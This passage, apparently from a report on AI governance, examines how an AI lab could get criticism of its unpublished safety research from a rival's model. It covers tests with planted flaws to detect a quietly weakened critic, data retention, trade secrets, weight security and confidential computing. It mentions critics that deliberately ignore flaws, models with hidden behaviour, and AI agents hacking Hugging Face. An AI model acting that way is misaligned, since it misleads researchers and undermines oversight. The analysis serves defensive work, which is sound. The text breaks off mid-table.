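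This assumes that Lab A already knows the 60%. If it has to measure both rates, for example by testing the critic before and after a suspected change, it needs about twice as many flaws in each run:

| Rate of the weakened critic | Flaws needed if the 60% is known | Flaws needed in each run if Lab A measures both rates |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 33 |
| 40% | 38 | 77 |
| 50% | 151 | 305 |

A small team could therefore detect severe weakening with fairly modest resources but would probably miss mild weakening. It could do somewhat better by using the same flaws in both runs and comparing the results flaw by flaw, as long as the critic has no memory of the first run.

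The calculation also treats the flaws as independent, but a classifier that weakens the review of one paper affects every flaw in it. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of flaws by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of flaws per paper and *r* measures how strongly their results are correlated. With five flaws per paper and an *r* of 0.5, 38 flaws give only about as much information as 13 independent ones. Lab A would do better to spread the flaws over many papers.

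Lab A has to plant flaws in papers close to its real work, such as published papers on interpretability or safety training, because a safeguard that responds to the subject of a request wouldn't be triggered by a paper on medical statistics. If the rival's model finds fewer flaws in these papers than in papers on other subjects, the flaws may just be harder to find. Lab A can check by giving both sets to another model, such as an open-weight one it runs itself. If that model does equally well on both sets and the rival's model does much worse on the safety papers, it is more likely that the rival's model has been weakened, though it might just know less about the subject.

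Lab A should also count false objections, because a weakened critic might still find as many flaws by guessing. If each test has a 4% chance of a false alarm, a team that tests every month has nearly a 40% chance of at least one in a year. So if a test goes badly, Lab A should repeat it with new flaws before complaining to Lab B.

Even after confirming a drop, Lab A would not know its cause. Lab B might have weakened the answers deliberately, released an update that reviews papers less well, or reduced the computing power behind each answer. Whatever the cause, Lab A should stop treating a lack of criticism from that model as a sign that a paper is sound. It would also have good grounds to ask Lab B what had changed. When customers pressed Anthropic for an explanation in June 2026, they got one within two days.

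## What does a lab reveal by sending unpublished research to a rival's model?

Lab A can test a critic on published papers without revealing anything new. But it most wants criticism of its unpublished lie detector paper, and a thorough critic would also need the code, data, transcripts and training details. Some of that material would be valuable to Lab B, and some would be dangerous if it leaked beyond Lab B.

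### Secrets in a safety paper

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything that bears on the company's safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. Lab A's files could contain both kinds, along with its customers' data.

| What the files may contain | Whom it would help | Can Lab A remove it and still get a useful critique? |
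|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the model's internal design) | competitors | often, unless the design explains the result |
| Training data and methods | competitors | partly, but not if the research is about training |
| Computing power used | competitors | usually |
| Weaknesses in monitoring | attackers | rarely, though Lab A can wait until it has fixed them |
| Records of incidents | attackers, and anyone suing Lab A | partly |
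| Customers' conversations | anyone who wants to exploit or embarrass the customers | yes for the method, no for the choice of sample |

The amount of computing power used is the easiest detail to hide. Suppose Lab A used 900 hours of chip time on its new detector and 300 on the older method it was compared with. A good critic should object that the comparison is unfair, and it can still do so if Lab A writes only that the new detector had three times as much computing power.

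Architecture is harder to leave out. Lab A can say that its detector reads the model's activity "about three quarters of the way through" without giving the number of layers. But if the model has an unusual design that lets it reason for longer without writing the steps down, the detector may work only because of that design. A critic that doesn't know about the design can't suggest this explanation. Labs guard architecture especially closely. Anthropic lets its staff share most information with METR but excludes model architectures because of the high risk of leaks, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. So a competitor could hardly expect to get more information than METR does.

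Weaknesses in monitoring matter more to attackers than to competitors. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that METR found vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting the system in use, a claim METR had not evaluated. A list of such vulnerabilities is much less dangerous once they are patched. Lab A could therefore wait until then to ask for a critique, but it wouldn't find out beforehand if its planned patch won't work.

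Incident records often contain passwords, the names of affected companies and lawyers' advice. Lab A can delete the passwords and replace the names without losing much. It should leave out the lawyers' advice, because showing it to an outsider can end the legal privilege that keeps it out of court. Lab A has also probably promised its customers not to pass on their conversations. Invented conversations in the same format would let a critic check the code, but not whether the real conversations were a fair sample.

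### When redaction hides the fault

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how much a shortened version can change what readers are able to criticise. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a true figure above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

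METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A rival's model with only the public text could have complained that Anthropic gave too little evidence, but it could not have pointed out how close the estimate was to two.

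METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, published alongside this review, had a similar problem. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop AI research from speeding up further. Readers of the public report have to take METR's word that it found no clear ones. METR also found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

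These documents were about the pace of AI progress, which is a more commercial subject than lie detection. Lab A could instead repeat the lie detector experiment on an open-weight model and send Lab B's model that version, with all of its code and data. This would expose faults in the method, such as a detector that measures length instead of lying, but not faults that arise only with Lab A's own model. Lab A would have to pay for the extra experiment, but it would also learn whether the method works on a second model.

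### From Lab A's computer to Lab B's servers

When Lab A sends the paper through the API, encryption protects it from eavesdroppers, but Lab B's servers then decrypt it so the model can read it. Confidential computing could keep the decrypted text from Lab B's staff, but a customer can't assume that an ordinary API uses it. If Lab A reaches the model through a cloud company or a coding tool, that provider may handle the text too. A model with web access could also accidentally leak part of the paper by searching for a distinctive phrase from it. Lab A can prevent this by turning off web search and supplying a folder of earlier papers instead.

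Lab B's safeguard classifiers then screen the request, and Lab B usually stores the request and answer temporarily so that it can investigate misuse. According to the companies' documentation, in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic normally kept API customers' requests and answers for up to 30 days, and Google kept those sent through its Gemini API for 55 days. None of the three trained models on paying API customers' text by default. The rules for personal accounts were looser. From late 2025, Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, so a researcher who pastes the paper into a personal account could expose it for far longer than one who uses the company's API account.

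These periods change if a request is flagged as possible misuse. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, and a provider's employees may read flagged requests to decide whether a customer has broken the rules. Lab A's records of deception, jailbreaks and successful attacks on a monitoring system are among its most sensitive files, and also the ones a classifier is most likely to flag.

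A court can also make a provider keep data past its usual deletion date. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output that it would normally have deleted. The order covered many ordinary API customers, who had nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI had to keep saving new output until late September.

### What zero retention promises

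Some business customers can negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers once the model has replied. The 2025 court order did not affect OpenAI's customers on such terms, because OpenAI had no stored copies to preserve. This is the best protection that an ordinary contract offers, but it has limits:

- Lab B's computers still process the text in readable form, and its classifiers may still screen it.
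- Lab B may keep records of the account's activity, such as the time and size of each request. A sudden burst of long documents from Lab A's safety team would tell it something.
- Features that need storage, such as uploaded files that a model can consult later, may fall outside the promise.
- Providers usually reserve exceptions for legal duties and for serious misuse.
- Lab A can't inspect Lab B's servers, so it has to trust that Lab B has set up the account correctly.

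Lab B may also refuse to offer zero retention for its best model. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic requires data retention for Fable 5 to run its new safety classifiers. Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a policy violation. It has a reasonable case, since some misuse shows only across many requests, and a provider that keeps nothing can't review earlier ones. But a lab that insists on zero retention then has to use a weaker critic.

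Microsoft left Fable 5 out of the models its staff could choose in its internal version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, according to The Verge, which The Decoder cites. All the other Claude models at Microsoft ran under zero-retention rules. Microsoft is a close commercial partner of both Anthropic and OpenAI and has many lawyers who can negotiate terms. If it would not accept 30 days of storage for its employees' code, Lab A's lawyers will probably ask hard questions about an unpublished paper.

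Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, went further and barred its staff from using Anthropic's tools for work from 10 July 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Alibaba put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software over possible security vulnerabilities. The ban came weeks after Anthropic's letter to the US Senate accusing Alibaba of distillation, so Alibaba may have had other reasons too. The security concern is still fair, because a coding tool can read many files on a programmer's computer, whereas a reviewer who sends one paper chooses exactly what to share. If a critic needs code, Lab A should give it access only to a separate copy of the project.

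Lab B has strong reasons not to misuse what it receives, because businesses would stop sending it confidential documents if they learned that its researchers had read a customer's files for ideas. But Lab B can see a good deal if it chooses to look. In 2025, Anthropic found out that OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code and publicly described the use, which suggests that somebody had examined how a competitor was using its account.

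### Trade secrets in a competitor's hands

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Such information can include the knowledge that an approach fails. If Lab A spent four months learning that a popular way of training honest models doesn't work, a competitor that found out could save four months.

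In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had submitted to a government agency, the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right in it. Business terms normally require Lab B to keep what customers send confidential, so Lab A would not lose its secret merely by using Lab B's API. A personal account gives much weaker protection. Even with a business account, a court might ask why Lab A had sent what it called a vital secret to its main competitor under standard terms. A separate confidentiality agreement that names the project and bars Lab B's employees from reading the files without permission would make Lab A's precautions look more reasonable.

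Lab A would struggle to prove misuse. Suppose Lab B releases a lie detector six months later that uses the same unusual trick. Trade-secret law allows independent invention, and the two labs hire similar people to work on similar problems, so Lab B's researchers may well have thought of it themselves. Lab A would need evidence that someone at Lab B had seen its files, but deleting the files to protect them also removes much of that evidence. Lab B could help by recording which employees open Lab A's requests and keeping that record after it deletes the requests.

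Lab B has a reason to want such a record too, because if it received Lab A's secrets and later built something similar, it could be sued even if it had done nothing wrong. Many companies refuse unsolicited ideas from outsiders for this reason. Lab B's lawyers might therefore prefer, as Lab A does, that no Lab B employee can see the material. Lab A should not rely on winning in court, because a judge can order a company to pay damages or stop using an idea but can't make its researchers forget it.

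### The dismissals at OpenAI

A safety researcher who shares material with outsiders can also get into trouble with their employer. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) explains in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

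OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, adds that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, or how.

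Korbak and Balesni connect their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints his post, in which he also wrote that he believed the real reason was his warnings that AI companies were losing the ability to monitor what their agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts and OpenAI's reply that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group.

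Wang, however, said OpenAI told her the problem was her access to an executive's email, which she had needed for recruiting and had asked the company to remove. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

The Journal's later report, which Hindustan Times republished, gives the most detail. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' architecture to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to chat with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had not approved the app for such use but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

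Balesni had given Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' written reasoning readable. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he first removed the company's secrets. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees also describes him as careful to remove sensitive details. Outsiders can't judge whether he removed enough, because nobody has published what he shared.

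The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to say or which app to use. OpenAI may also have evidence it can't release without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, but as long as it gives no specifics, outsiders have little reason to prefer its version. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sides mostly with the researchers but accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for staying quiet about a dismissal. He also quotes the letter's request that OpenAI explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

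Korbak was talking to an organisation that his employer had invited in. A researcher who sent an unpublished paper to a competitor's model on their own initiative would have a much weaker defence, even if the model found a serious error. Lab A should first approve in writing which files may go, to which model and through which account, and the account should keep a record that Lab A's security team can check. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and without such rules people at Lab A might decide that it is safest never to ask.

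### Why not publish the research?

Labs could publish much of their safety research, and then any lab could ask any model to criticise it. They already publish a good deal. In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote a paper on monitoring models' reasoning with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which shows that competitors can work openly even on a method they all use in their products. A lie detector tested on an open-weight model contains little that a competitor could exploit, and if Lab A published the work, people could read it as well as models.

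The labs reply, as Anthropic did about its redactions to METR's report, that some important details would also help others. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to make sure outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks, but it quotes no lab on this point.

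This is a good reason to hold back a training recipe or a working attack on a monitoring system, but a poor reason to hold back a whole paper because two of its paragraphs contain such details. It also doesn't cover less respectable reasons for delay, such as unflattering results or the time it takes to prepare a paper for release, and outsiders can't tell which reason kept a particular paper private.

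Publication may also come too late to affect Lab A's decision to rely on the detector. But if Lab A intends to publish in two months, sending the paper to Lab B's model today risks at most two months of secrecy. For most work on lie detection that is a small risk, and Lab A could reasonably take it using an ordinary business account. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the training details, which Lab A never plans to publish, or to the unfixed weaknesses, which it can't safely publish yet.

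## Can a rival's model be run inside the lab that needs the criticism?

Lab A could show a critic its training details and unfixed weaknesses if the critic ran on Lab A's own computers and could send nothing out. That would require a copy of the critic's weights, which labs don't normally give to competitors. Some other arrangements offer part of the same benefit. Since December 2026, Amazon has offered to install Claude in customers' buildings, and several companies sell or are developing systems that run a model while hiding it from the machine's owner. Lab A can also download an open-weight model today, usually without asking anyone.

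### Why Lab B keeps its weights

When Lab A uses Lab B's model through an API, Lab B can count the requests, screen them and close the account. Lab B loses these controls once Lab A has the weights. Lab A could then run the model as much as it liked, remove its refusals with further training, or study its design and build on it. Lab B could demand the copy back but could never be sure that Lab A hadn't kept another. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that a developer that publishes its weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse.

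Running a model also costs far less than training it. In a report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already had the weights could generate text for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Even if Lab A were completely honest, its copy of the model would be only as safe as Lab A's computers. A thief who couldn't break into Lab B could try Lab A, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers reach weights. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, and arguably two had. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a statement in which OpenAI gives security as a reason for offering its best models only through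 an API.

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers that each level should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | access logs, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
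| SL4 | leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | the most capable states in their top-priority operations | storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

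Labs have since made their own security commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It aimed these mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's security levels and recommended higher ones as models became better at speeding up AI research. That ability would also make a model a useful critic, so labs may guard the best critics most closely.

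If Lab A tried to copy the weights, that would fall under SL3, which covers industrial espionage. But Lab A would have an advantage over most spies, because the machine would be in its own building.

There is still a good argument for bringing the model to the research, because weights are a very large file, while research findings are small and hard to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. If a machine could send out only one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave, while the text of a long paper would take about a second. A limit on outgoing data could therefore protect Lab B's model in Lab A's building, but it would do almost nothing to protect Lab A's paper in Lab B's building. However, RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and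 how much they interfere with normal use.

### What each lab must trust

Each of these routes requires some trust:

| Route | Lab A must trust | Lab B must trust | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company serves Lab B's model | the cloud company with its research | the cloud company with its weights | established |
| Cloud company installs the model at Lab A | the cloud company's equipment and updates | the cloud company to keep the weights from Lab A | offered for Claude since 2 December 2026 |
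| Confidential computing on Lab A's machine | the hardware, and Lab B's software not to leak | the hardware, and whoever controls the decryption key | commercial for hiding customers' data; early for hiding weights from customers |
| Open-weight model | the developer not to have built in hidden behaviour | nobody, since the weights are public | established |

### Through a cloud company

Anthropic already lets large cloud companies run Claude. Lab A could use it through Amazon's Bedrock service, and its requests would go to Amazon's computers. Amazon says that model providers can't see what Bedrock customers send, and that neither it nor the providers train models on that material. Lab A would then have to trust Amazon, but not Anthropic, to keep the research confidential.

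That is an improvement if the cloud company is a less direct competitor. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Google sells access to Claude while also building Gemini. If OpenAI got Claude's criticism through Google, it would be sending its paper to another rival.

Customers can also pay for more isolation. Microsoft offers private servers that send nothing to outside AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which cites The Information and calls the approach costly. The company that operates a private cloud can usually still read the text, as GitLab (2026) notes in a comparison written to promote a sealed alternative.

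None of this gives Lab A a right to the model. Cloud companies normally pass on the model owner's terms, and the owner can ask them to refuse a competitor, as happened when xAI's staff lost access to Claude in Cursor.

### On Lab A's own premises

In December 2025, AWS launched AI Factories, a service in which it builds and runs its own equipment inside a customer's data centre. A year later, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that the service would include Claude. Anthropic had never before let Claude run in a customer's own building. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), though ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* adds that availability depends on location.

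The customer provides space and electricity, and AWS provides and operates the chips, networking and storage. Lab A would send requests through the same Bedrock API that cloud customers use, but the requests and answers would stay in its building. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* reports that Claude's automated safety checks also run on site and that any retained data stays there, but that management and software updates pass through an outside AWS region.

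Running the rival's model in Lab A's own data centre would solve much of Lab A's confidentiality problem. If the model requires 30 days of data retention, the text would at least be stored there. But the machine would still have an outside connection, and Lab A would want to know exactly what data passes over it. The safety checks could also still interrupt a review.

The customer doesn't get a copy of the model that it can open. AWS says its new Nitro v7 hardware gives AWS staff no access to the chips' contents. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that this hardware is one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude leave its usual environments. ENTER.CO points out that these are the companies' own claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) says a third party had checked the limits on staff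 access in an earlier version of Nitro, but that check doesn't establish how well the new version works.

Early interest comes from organisations with strict rules about where their data may go. Amazon said that the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal-technology company Forlex and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras were looking to use the service. Petrobras said only that it was exploring the idea. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that Akbank already uses the service, which goes further than Amazon's announcement. He also reports that Claude Fable is available only in some regions.

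Anthropic can probably accept not seeing a bank's requests, because banks don't build rival models. If the customer were Lab A, Anthropic couldn't read the requests to check whether the lab was asking for criticism or collecting training data, and would have to rely on the automated checks. It would therefore have more reason to refuse a competitor here than on its ordinary API.

The service would also be expensive for a team that only wants a few papers reviewed. AWS lets a customer share an installation with a group it trusts, such as research institutions and partners in a regulated industry, so several labs might be able to split the cost. They would all still depend on AWS and Anthropic, as customers in general do (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude on-premises*).

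### Confidential computing

A model normally needs unencrypted text and weights to run. Methods that calculate on encrypted numbers exist, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered them too slow for large models. Confidential computing therefore decrypts both the text and the weights, but only inside a sealed part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. Even the machine's operating system can't read the memory inside it, and the usual debugging tools don't work there.

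NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run large models, has published a design for running a company's private model on a customer's machine. Between Lab A and Lab B it would work roughly like this:

1. Lab B encrypts the weights, sends them to Lab A and specifies which hardware and software may use them.
2. Lab A starts the approved software in the sealed environment.
3. The hardware measures what is running and signs a report with a key built into the chip at the factory. This step is called attestation.
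4. A key service compares the report with Lab B's conditions. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the sealed environment.
5. Lab A sends in its paper and receives the criticism. Lab B sees neither.

Attestation could also help Lab A detect silent changes to a critic. If the approved software checks a digital fingerprint of the weights, Lab A can confirm that the same model answered in March and in June. Lab A still wouldn't know whether Lab B had supplied its best model, so it would need to test the critic with planted flaws at least once.

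Companies already sell the part of this arrangement that protects the customer. In August 2026, GitLab let customers who host its programming platform themselves connect it to Privatemode, a service that runs models in sealed hardware. In September, Cohere released an encrypted version of its Model Vault. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the encryption is meant to stop both Cohere and the cloud provider from reading a request, even while the model processes it. Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data.

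Lab B would also need protection from Lab A, and the technology for that is less mature. In September 2026, OPAQUE released a draft standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that lets a developer set conditions for decrypting its weights and withdraw access later. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the standard "protects the model from the customer", while current products do the reverse. OPAQUE reports running the key exchange on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public version is a preview for developers. Its 91 tests use artificial evidence and don't check the GPU's cryptography, so passing them shows that the program's logic works, but not that a particular machine is secure.

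Even a finished system would have several weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of chip, and Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether someone has extracted the key from the hardware. If Lab A keeps the machine, it could examine the chip for months, so Lab B would be safer if the machine were in a building that neither lab controlled.

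NVIDIA's design also doesn't protect Lab A from malicious software supplied by Lab B. Lab A could reduce that risk by having someone audit the software and by blocking every outgoing connection except the one to the key service. A corrupt administrator of the key service could release Lab B's weights, and the seal doesn't prevent distillation, because Lab A would still receive the model's answers.

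The sealed mode slows the model little, according to the chips' maker. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal performance, with protection across as many as eight linked GPUs (the chips that run the model). Eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips have about 1.4 terabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it would fit, with some room left for the text it is working on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had up to a few trillion parameters. A model with three trillion would need more than one group of eight, and the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design didn't cover the security of connections between the chips.

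Tools of this kind have drawbacks besides speed. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) judge that they probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before people can rely on them at scale. For example, they note that sealed environments still required all parties to be online at the same time. A purely mathematical proof of which model produced an answer would remove the need to trust the chip, but according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

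The labs have their own reasons to improve confidential computing. RAND's experts widely agreed in 2024 that it was the next big step in protecting weights, though it wasn't yet ready for production. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect both weights and users' data. So Lab B might have built much of the system for its own servers before Lab A asked for it.

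### Open-weight models as critics

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. Lab A can run it on a computer with no internet connection and give it the transcripts, training details and unfixed weaknesses. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman already runs open models on disconnected servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Lab A can also read all the critic's reasoning and keep the same version as long as it likes, so its measurements with planted flaws stay valid. No outside classifier interrupts the work, and Lab B can't close Lab A's account. This loss of control worries Amodei, but it helps Lab A here.

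The critic would be weaker than the best closed models, but possibly not by much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind in general ability. The gap may be different for criticising safety research, so Lab A would have to test that. Still, if closed models were useful reviewers four months ago, a good open one is probably worth trying now.

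Running a rival's model with a trillion parameters would take a server like the eight-chip one described above, or twice the memory if each parameter takes two bytes. GitLab describes the need for GPUs and specialist staff as a major obstacle for ordinary businesses. An AI lab has both, and one server is a tiny share of its hardware.

Some open-weight models come from Lab A's direct rivals. Anthropic, for example, could privately run OpenAI's gpt-oss models as critics from the GPT family, though they date from 2025. Their licence, like that of DeepSeek's R1, puts no practical limit on this use. Meta's Llama licences have been stricter, requiring companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at a model's release to ask for permission, which would affect Google. A licence may also restrict what Lab A does with the criticism.

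Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American officials have become more suspicious of them. Axios reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones. Advocates of open models fear these concerns will lead to restrictions on all open models, including those not made by distillation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A copy Lab A had already downloaded would keep working, but Lab A might no longer be allowed to use it.

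Models from a developer that Lab A doesn't trust also pose a security risk, because they could contain hidden behaviour. A critic with no network connection can't send the research anywhere, and a person can check each objection it raises. The remaining danger is that it deliberately ignores certain flaws. Lab A could test for this by planting flaws, but it would find only the blind spots it thought to test for.

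### When the critic is partly a copy

An open-weight model distilled from a leading model may have inherited its mistakes, because distillation trains a model to match the original's answers whether or not they are right. For example, if 200 of the original's answers contain the false claim that a certain statistical test is valid for small samples, the distilled model is trained to repeat that claim. It may also pick up habits, such as raising the same few objections to every paper.

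This matters most when the original is Lab A's own model. A Claude-based student would be a poor second opinion for Anthropic, since it would tend to miss what Claude misses. It might be a useful critic for OpenAI, because it could reproduce some of the ways Claude's perspective differs from that of OpenAI's models. How much a student inherits depends on how much of its training came from one source, which developers often don't disclose. The American claims about Chinese models are still allegations, and two models can resemble each other because both learned from the same public text.

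Lab A can test the open model on planted flaws and count how many it finds that Lab A's own model misses. If it finds almost none of these, it isn't worth adding as a critic, whatever the reason, so Lab A doesn't need to determine the open model's ancestry.

### Models that nobody sells

Through any of these routes, Lab A can use only the models Lab B chooses to offer, which may not include its strongest. Claude Mythos 5, for example, went only to vetted partners. Labs also use new models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. If Lab A used its own unreleased model to help write the paper, the best rival model available to criticise it could be a generation behind.

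Cloud services, on-site installation and sealed hardware could make Lab B more willing to share an unreleased model, because they reduce the risk. But Lab B would still have to agree to share it, and that would let a competitor learn how good its next model is. Even a list of the model's objections to a paper would give Lab A some idea.

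## Can outside evaluators supply the second opinion?

Outside evaluators already see material that no lab would send to a competitor, and some work with several labs. A METR team has worked inside Anthropic since October 2026, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The public terms cover what these evaluators may see and publish, but not whether they may show one lab's unpublished research to another lab's model, which they would have to do to arrange cross-lab critique.

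### What METR can see at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools on a par with that of its own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes the architecture of Anthropic's models, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that it also excludes customers' data and legally privileged material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the question justifies it.

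METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto a publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. The METR team doing this work also has to keep it from other METR staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

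Only METR has these terms. CNA describes three tiers of evaluators. The lowest tier carries out narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public. The top tier also gets the employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

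These rights took negotiation. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that publishing the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme, which involves METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a research lab that evaluates models for safety risks). Each has its own task and terms.

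| Lab and evaluator | Subject | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | risks, incidents and company practices | similar to a risk assessment employee's | no veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise |
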